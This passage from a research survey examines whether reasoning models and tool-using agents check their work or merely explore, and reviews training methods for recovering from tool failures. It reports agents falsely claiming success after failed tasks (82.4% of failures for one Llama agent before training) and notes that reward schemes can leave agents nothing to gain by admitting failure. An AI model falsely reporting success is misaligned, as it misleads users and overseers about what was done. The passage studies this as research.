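Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite in the thinking version of Qwen3, which was right more often in attempts where it revised a step than in its other attempts at the same problem. The amount of training may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied were trained for at most 1,000 steps, and the smallest improved only from 31% to 35% on maths.

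Reconsideration did help when the researchers triggered it. They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to many continuations. They then added a sentence telling the model to reconsider and had it answer again. When entropy was high, this raised accuracy on all three kinds of problem, with a gain of 8.41 points on MATH-500. Some of the improvement could have come simply from the second attempt.

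Newer models still correct few of their wrong answers. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase through the shape, position or sound of their parts. The table compares the first and last answers in the visible reasoning of five models. Its last column shows how often a model made an effective revision after noting a conflict, such as one between its answer and a clue.

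| Model | First answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answer right | Conflicts that led to an effective revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 33.1% |

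All eleven models had more right answers at the end than at the start, but none corrected more than 22.8% of its wrong first answers. Longer reasoning did not guarantee more corrections. Kimi K3 wrote about 15 times as much visible reasoning as Qwen 3.8 Max but corrected about half as large a share of its wrong first answers. This comparison is rough because companies differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged only 105 characters per puzzle.

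Models also abandoned better ideas after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro reached a better reading of a puzzle 1,084 times and failed to keep it 653 of those times. When Guo and colleagues had models search along several branches, some produced the right answer but didn't select it. Exploring more helps only so much if the model can't recognise which result is right.

### When the doubt comes from outside

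A model can't act on a check unless it detects a possible error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this in four open non-reasoning models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. After each step of a maths solution, the model rated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see these ratings, located the first wrong step in 2,017 faulty solutions.

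At that step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models'. Theron also calculated how well the ratings separated steps before the first error from later ones, comparing only steps at the same position. The four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

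Theron then cut solutions off after the wrong step, changed both confidence ratings and let the model continue. As a control, he did the same after sound steps. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, own rating | Wrong step, rated 95% | Wrong step, rated 10% | Sound step, rated 95% | Sound step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
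| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The first column of results gives the success rate when the model tries again from the wrong step without any added doubt. Adding a low rating raised that rate in every model, even though the rating, much like the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, gave no information about the mistake. Telling the model that the step contained an error worked better still, with success rates from 13.3% for Mistral to 43.0% for Phi-4. The Phi-4 figures are less certain because they come from only 25 problems.

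But the models couldn't tell whether the doubt was justified, and a low rating after a sound step made all four less accurate. Whether a monitor that inserts doubt does more good than harm therefore depends on how many of its alarms are true. Let G be the gain in accuracy after a wrong step and L the loss after a sound one. Inserting doubt pays off only if the share of true alarms is greater than

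L / (G + L)

For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms need to be true. For Qwen, 36% is enough. In a solution with many steps, the monitor may also raise a false alarm before the model has made any mistake.

These models could repair some errors once something prompted them to, but they rarely started a check themselves, so there is little evidence that their successes came from self-verification. Theron cautions that the finding may not extend to models with reasoning training. A model's stated confidence percentage may also miss uncertainty present in its token probabilities, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used to decide when reconsidering would help.

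### Fewer calls, and more of them successful

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest agents made fewer tool calls than weaker ones. If agents recovered mainly by trying more things, the strongest would probably make the most calls. The researchers trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to use tools such as a code interpreter, and tested them mostly on competition maths. Weaker agents tended to be "reactive", thinking briefly and calling tools often, while the strongest were "deliberative", thinking for longer before each call. Over 70% of the deliberative agents' calls succeeded, a substantially higher share than for the reactive agents, though this measures the success of individual calls, not of tasks.

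This counts against exploration as the whole explanation, but it isn't evidence of checking either. An agent that thinks carefully before a call may avoid a bad call, but it can check a tool's result only after the call. An agent that makes fewer errors would also have a high share of successful calls. Yu and colleagues planted no faults, so their results can't show how agents with either style handle a wrong result. The better training recipes also penalised very long outputs, which might have discouraged frequent calls.

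Reasoning training can reduce an agent's contact with outside evidence. Yu and colleagues started training from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length. It scored well on maths but hardly called the tool, and the number of calls fell towards zero as training continued. Such models do use search engines for questions that need outside knowledge. When they try to solve a problem by reasoning alone, they may make fewer failed calls, but they also have no tool results to check their reasoning against.

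### Agents told to keep exploring

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of exploration. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, but an agent can use only the tools that its searches return. Each task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. In some runs, the benchmark blocks tools the agent needs and offers replacements that return an error, return a wrong value or do a different job. Every task can still be completed in at least one way.

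GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks when no routes were blocked. Its success rate fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that was the longest route. The drop to 11.4% doesn't support any one of the three explanations over the others, because a longer route also gives the agent more chances to make new errors.

Liu and colleagues then made agents explore further. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to continue, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points and remained far below their scores without blocking. The message also gave the agents an advantage, because it appeared only after wrong answers. Huang and colleagues had found that similar feedback accounted for earlier reports of successful self-correction.

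Like the models that abandoned better readings of a rebus, agents in failed runs had often found a tool that could advance the task but did not use it. They had already found such a tool before 71.1% of the calls that made no progress in runs with blocking, and before 78.0% in runs without it. Agents tended to choose from their most recent searches, even when an earlier one had returned something more useful.

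Some exploration is still necessary. Among the ten models, those that found more new kinds of information in their searches completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.90. But searching more did not always mean finding more. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 58 turns per task and made about ten searches for every tool call, yet completed 52.2% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20 turns, with fewer than two searches per tool call, and completed 77.1%.

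When Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools but varied how the replacements behaved, all four models they tested scored lowest when the replacements silently returned wrong values. In runs that mixed the types of replacement, agents used such a value in a later call in 42.2% of cases. They never did this with an error message, which is unsurprising because an error message contains no usable value. One would expect this pattern from agents that rely on visible failures to decide when to try something else.

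In runs without blocking, Liu and colleagues also label 3.0% of failures "weak recovery", meaning that the agent made a call that did not advance the task, later made progress again, and still failed. They take this as evidence that agents rarely recover. But the figure leaves out every run in which an agent went off course, recovered and completed the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

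### What an equal budget would show

The prediction about fixed budgets is the hardest to judge from these experiments, because reasoning models usually write many more tokens than other models on the same task. A fair comparison would let the other models use as many tokens, perhaps by trying the task several times.

Suppose a non-reasoning agent recovers from an explicit fault in 30% of attempts, and a reasoning agent recovers in 50% but uses twice as many tokens. Two independent attempts by the non-reasoning agent would use the same number of tokens as one by the reasoning agent, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the agent or its software can tell which attempt worked, the reasoning agent has no advantage for the same number of tokens.

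Silent faults would make the comparison more informative. If the sales database always returns the same half of the table, repeating the query gives the same wrong total. If a reasoning agent still did better than another agent with the same budget and access to the same evidence, it would probably be checking its results.

Existing studies cover only parts of a comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models with the same budget of tokens and calls. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses when they compared debate with voting, but their problems involved no tools. Kraishan's reasoning models could use extra tokens but did not recover more often, so there was no advantage for the extra tokens to explain. ToolMaze's recovery cost and RetryRealistic's retry counts measure effort, but neither study gives both kinds of model the same budget.

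It is unclear how much of reasoning models' recovery comes from checking and how much from extra attempts. Finding out would require planting the same explicit and silent faults for both kinds of model and holding both budgets equal, which no one has yet done.

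## What kind of training teaches a model to recover?

Models recover best from failures when their training has included failures. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts gives it some practice at recovering, but rewards avoiding an error at least as much as recovering from one. Training on deliberately introduced failures made agents better at recovering, and in the two experiments that also tested them on tasks where nothing failed, they did no worse. How far the skill carries over to other tools is less certain.

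### What clean demonstrations leave out

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example solutions. If none of the examples contains a mistake, the model never sees how to recover from one. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) describes the same problem in a self-driving car that learned only from correct driving. On real roads, the car gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had little guidance on returning to the middle. Its developers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

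Tool-using agents show a similar weakness. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared untrained models with versions trained only on successful runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. It tested both on injected failures such as timeouts and malformed results. The recovery rate is the share of these failures that the agent recovered from, as judged by GPT-5. In each cell, the first figure is for the untrained model and the second is for the trained version.

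| Model | Tasks completed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.5% / 60.4% | 37.7% / 33.5% |
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 52.9% / 56.8% | 49.9% / 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6% / 57.4% | 23.8% / 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% / 47.3% | 21.8% / 49.2% |

After training on clean examples, Qwen completed many more tasks but recovered slightly less often. Gemma's recovery rate rose much less than its task success. Llama was the exception, with both scores rising by almost 30 points. Clean examples can therefore help with recovery, perhaps because a model that has learned to call a tool can also repeat the call.

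### How a reward for success credits a recovery

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, so the mistakes it meets are ones it really makes. Many developers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The advantage of an attempt with reward R is

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

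Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to book a flight. In three, it enters the right date and books the flight. In the other five, it enters a wrong date and gets an error message. Two of these attempts correct the date and book the flight, while the other three repeat the failed call until they run out of steps. If a booking earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then μ is 0.625 and σ is about 0.48. Each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and each failed one −1.29. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain a choice shows roughly which way training pushes it:

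| Choice | Attempts with this choice | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the right date first time | 3 successes | +2.3 |
| Enter a wrong date | 2 successes, 3 failures | −2.3 |
| Correct the date after the error | 2 successes | +1.5 |
| Repeat the failed call | 3 failures | −3.9 |

Training makes the agent more likely to correct the date after an error and less likely to repeat the call, even though nobody wrote an example of a correction. But it also makes the agent more likely to enter the right date the first time. An attempt that recovers from an error receives no more reward than one without errors, and as errors become rarer, the agent gets less practice at recovering from them.

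If an agent's eight attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore can't strengthen a recovery that the agent never makes. *Bench2Robust*, which trains agents with faulty tools, reduces this problem by giving partial credit for correct actions in failed attempts. Without this credit, 38% of its training tasks would have given every attempt the same reward.

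Rewarding shorter attempts can even discourage recovery. In *Bench2Robust*, an agent that completes a task loses 2% of the full reward for each turn after the twelfth. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, six in 12 turns without an error and two in 15 turns after recovering from one. The rewards are 1 and 0.94, but dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference, giving the six clean attempts an advantage of +0.58 and the two recoveries −1.73. Training therefore makes both the errors and the recoveries less likely.

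When a model can learn to avoid an error, a reward for the final outcome does not favor learning to recover from it instead. This helps explain why reinforcement learning mainly improved first answers in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, and answers given without the zoom tool in those by Ma and colleagues.

### Paying for improvement

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to answer a question, review the answer without outside help and answer again. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, the models stopped correcting themselves and learned to give their best answer first and leave it unchanged.

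The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while its first answers stay close to those of the original model, so it still has mistakes to correct. In the second, it trains on both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Ordinary training produced models that didn't correct themselves, even when the researchers added the bonus and let the first attempt share credit for the second.

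Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.2 points lower on its second answers to MATH problems than on its first. After it, the model scored 4.4 points higher on its second answers, an improvement of 15.6 points. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the corresponding improvement was about 9 points. Most of the gain on MATH came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model did this on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after, while the share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

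Kumar and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over ten attempts. The original model never did better than on its first attempt, and a version fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and corrected answers stopped improving after its second. SCoRe trained the model on only two attempts, but accuracy still rose slightly after the second before levelling off.

### Imitating the correction of planted errors

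Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from examples to correct itself. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One version of each model learned only from correct step-by-step solutions. The other learned from a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

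To create each error, the researchers replaced a correct step with a wrong one, then added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the model to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so that it would learn to react to errors without learning to make them.

The corrections helped little. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, but not at all for Gemma. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the trained models continue them. Some of these errors were planted, and others were made by the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the model wrote that it had made a mistake.

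| Model and task | After a planted error | After a real mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even when the models noticed a mistake, they often failed to correct it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of real mistakes. When it failed to correct a real mistake, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time.

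The planted errors covered the kinds of mistake that models make. Wu and colleagues took 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model and generated 10,000 possible errors for each faulty step. The model's exact mistake was among them in 95% to 99% of cases. The planted errors differed from real mistakes in where they occurred. They were placed at random steps, which the model would usually have got right, whereas a real mistake occurs at a step where the model tends to make it. When the model retries that step, it may still assign the wrong result the highest probability.

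The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the failure either, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, and recognition of real mistakes collapsed in Sudoku too. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked better. But they didn't train any of these models with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows a weakness of training on planted errors and doesn't measure any advantage of reinforcement learning. Larger models might also generalise better from the same examples.

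Tsui had more success with imitation. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on text by reasoning models greatly reduced its blind spot. The two results are compatible, because Tsui measured much of this improvement on errors that another model had planted in easy problems, and the models of Wu and colleagues also handled planted errors well. The training texts also differed, since Tsui's came from models rechecking their own work and had no fixed phrase inserted at random steps. Imitation can teach a model to recheck its work, which is enough when the model can already produce the right answer but helps much less when it would repeat the mistake.

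### Training agents on failed tool calls

An agent that gets an error message has an advantage over a model reviewing its own arithmetic, because the message is evidence from outside the model. But the agent may not use that evidence. Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Failure makes the agent stronger* that agents are usually trained to get a single tool call right, and that they tend to repeat the mistake after a failed call.

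*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's failed calls into new training tasks. The agent first makes eight attempts at a step, as in ordinary GRPO. When a call is wrong, the training software adds an error message to the record and has the agent try several times to recover from that point. It compares these recoveries only with each other, so they are no longer scored against first tries that succeeded. The agent can still learn from a task on which all eight first attempts failed.

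A separate model is given the correct call and writes the error messages, which describe what is wrong without revealing the answer. Two human annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal it.

On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% with the added recoveries. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the recovery rate (the share of tasks with at least one failed call that the agent still completed) rose by 5.7 points, and success without any failed call rose by 1.75 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from better recovery. If the 1.75 points are a share of all tasks, recovery accounts for the other 2.25 of the 4 points gained over ordinary GRPO, or a little over half.

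More training alone doesn't explain the gain from the extra practice, because ordinary GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of updates. When every error message was the same general request to check the call, the score was 44.0%, so more than half of the gain depended on specific messages, which real tools don't always provide.

In one example, an agent had to find and move files, and a path it was using became invalid. After ordinary GRPO, the agent tried to list files with a command option that doesn't exist. After training on recoveries, it searched for the file before trying again. Searching for the file first is closer to self-verification than to exploration.

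Vuddanti and colleagues instead trained their agent, PALADIN, by imitation on more than 50,000 examples, about 80% of which contained a failure. GPT-5 wrote what the agent should do after a failure, such as wait and retry, correct a parameter, switch tools or stop with an explanation. While working, PALADIN also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and followed the recommended response.

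Llama's recovery rate rose from 21.8% to 79.8%, and Qwen's from 37.7% to 94.7%. Much of the improvement came from the stored examples that the agent received as advice during the task. Without them, the rates were 48.6% and 73.3%. Llama's 48.6% was no better than the 49.2% it reached after training on successful ToolBench runs.

These large gains still need to be confirmed by an independent test. GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the grading may have favoured agents that had learned to respond as GPT-5 would. The study's task success rate also combines runs with and without failures, so it can't show whether training affected success on runs without failures. The measurements also depend on how long the model keeps going. Llama took about 3.1 steps per task after training, up from 2.3 before, which could reflect either extra effort or fewer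 early exits.

Imitation may have worked in PALADIN but failed in Wu and colleagues' experiment because the training examples showed different kinds of error. Tool failures such as timeouts look much the same to every model, so examples of them can closely resemble the failures an agent will later meet. Examples of planted mistakes can be much less like an agent's own, because arithmetic mistakes depend on the model that makes them.

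### Rewarding success with faulty tools

*Bench2Robust* comes closest to adding tool failures to ordinary reasoning training. It takes Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which can already reason at length, and trains it by reinforcement learning on 937 customer-service tasks for a shop. Each group contains eight attempts with working tools and eight with faults. At first, the agent can recover from every fault by retrying. Later, some faults block one tool for the whole task, so the agent has to use another. In the last stage, faults make some tasks impossible to complete.

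The untrained model recovered too rarely to learn much from its own attempts, so during training it received advice listing alternative tools, each fault's recovery rate in earlier runs, and rules such as retrying at least once. The table shows how often the agent completed 402 new tasks with its standard tools.

| Agent | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no advice | 64.3% | 20.1% |
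| Trained, no advice | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained, with advice | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Without advice, training raised the success rate under faults by 6.3 points and barely changed the rate without faults. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from better general ability, although the study measured completed tasks rather than individual recoveries. Advice alone helped more than training alone. Each model was trained only once, so a repeat might give a somewhat larger or smaller gain.

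Training also helped more with some faults than with others. When both agents had advice, the trained agent's success rate was 10.5 points higher on tasks with subtly wrong values, but only 1.0 point higher on tasks with malformed replies. The advice had already helped a great deal with malformed replies but had slightly lowered success with wrong values.

Practice on failures can also teach bad habits. Without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, as more than 80% of the agent's behaviour became repetitive. The training environment also makes retries safer than in real use, because a call that returns an error never takes effect. An agent that learns to rely on this could repeat an action that had already taken effect, as agents did in Li's tests.

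### New tools and unfamiliar faults

The benefits carried over unevenly to new tools. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two customer-service benchmarks with tools that had not appeared in training. Across five settings, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate was 2.5 to 12.2 percentage points higher than after ordinary GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point in either shop setting. These are overall success rates, so better first tool calls may have contributed as much as better recovery.

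The gains from training in *Bench2Robust* carried over less to other tasks. Without advice, training on shop tasks raised the agent's success under faults by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool use. On telecom tasks, the difference was within the noise. Training and testing used the same nine kinds of fault, so none of these tests shows how the agent would handle a new kind.

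Vuddanti and colleagues did test errors that were missing from PALADIN's stored examples. On these errors, Llama's recovery rate fell from 79.8% to 71.6%, and the reasoning model AM-Thinking-v1's fell from 96.1% to 93.4%. With unfamiliar tools, PALADIN reportedly kept 95.2% of its recovery performance. Agents may only need to recognise that a new error resembles one they know, since many errors call for the same few responses. But a silent fault, such as a plausible total computed from half of a sales table, can look like a correct result. None of the three studies shows that training prepares an agent for silent faults it has never met.

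### Is reasoning training enough?

Reasoning training can teach recovery as a by-product when the model makes errors during training, sometimes repairs them and is rewarded for the result. This is common in mathematics, where a model can catch a mistake and redo the calculation within the same attempt. If its tools always work during training, the model gets no such practice in recovering from tool failures.

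Before its training in *Bench2Robust*, the agent had already learned to reason at length, but its success rate fell from 64.3% to 20.1% when about 40% of its tool calls could go wrong. Qwen3-8B, a larger model that ran without thinking, fell from 58.3% to 33.3%. The models differ in size as well as reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning training made recovery worse, but that training didn't make the smaller model robust. The 40% fault rate was deliberately severe. With faults in about 5% of calls, the smaller model still completed 53.2% of tasks.

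*Bench2Robust* also reports that ordinary GRPO changed success under faults by less than a point. This is weak evidence that recovery needs special training, because ordinary GRPO didn't improve success without faults either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ordinary GRPO raised the overall score by 14 points and the recovery practice added another 4. Much of what an agent needs after an error, such as calling tools correctly and tracking a task's state, may therefore come from general training.

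Failures in the training environment seem most useful for teaching responses that the model rarely tries on its own, including stopping and admitting that it can't finish the task. *Bench2Robust* gives no reward for stopping, even when every route is blocked. PALADIN's examples include justified stops, and the share of failures after which its Llama agent falsely claimed success fell from 82.4% to 19.3%. If every training task has an answer and only that answer is rewarded, an agent gains nothing by admitting that it couldn't find one.
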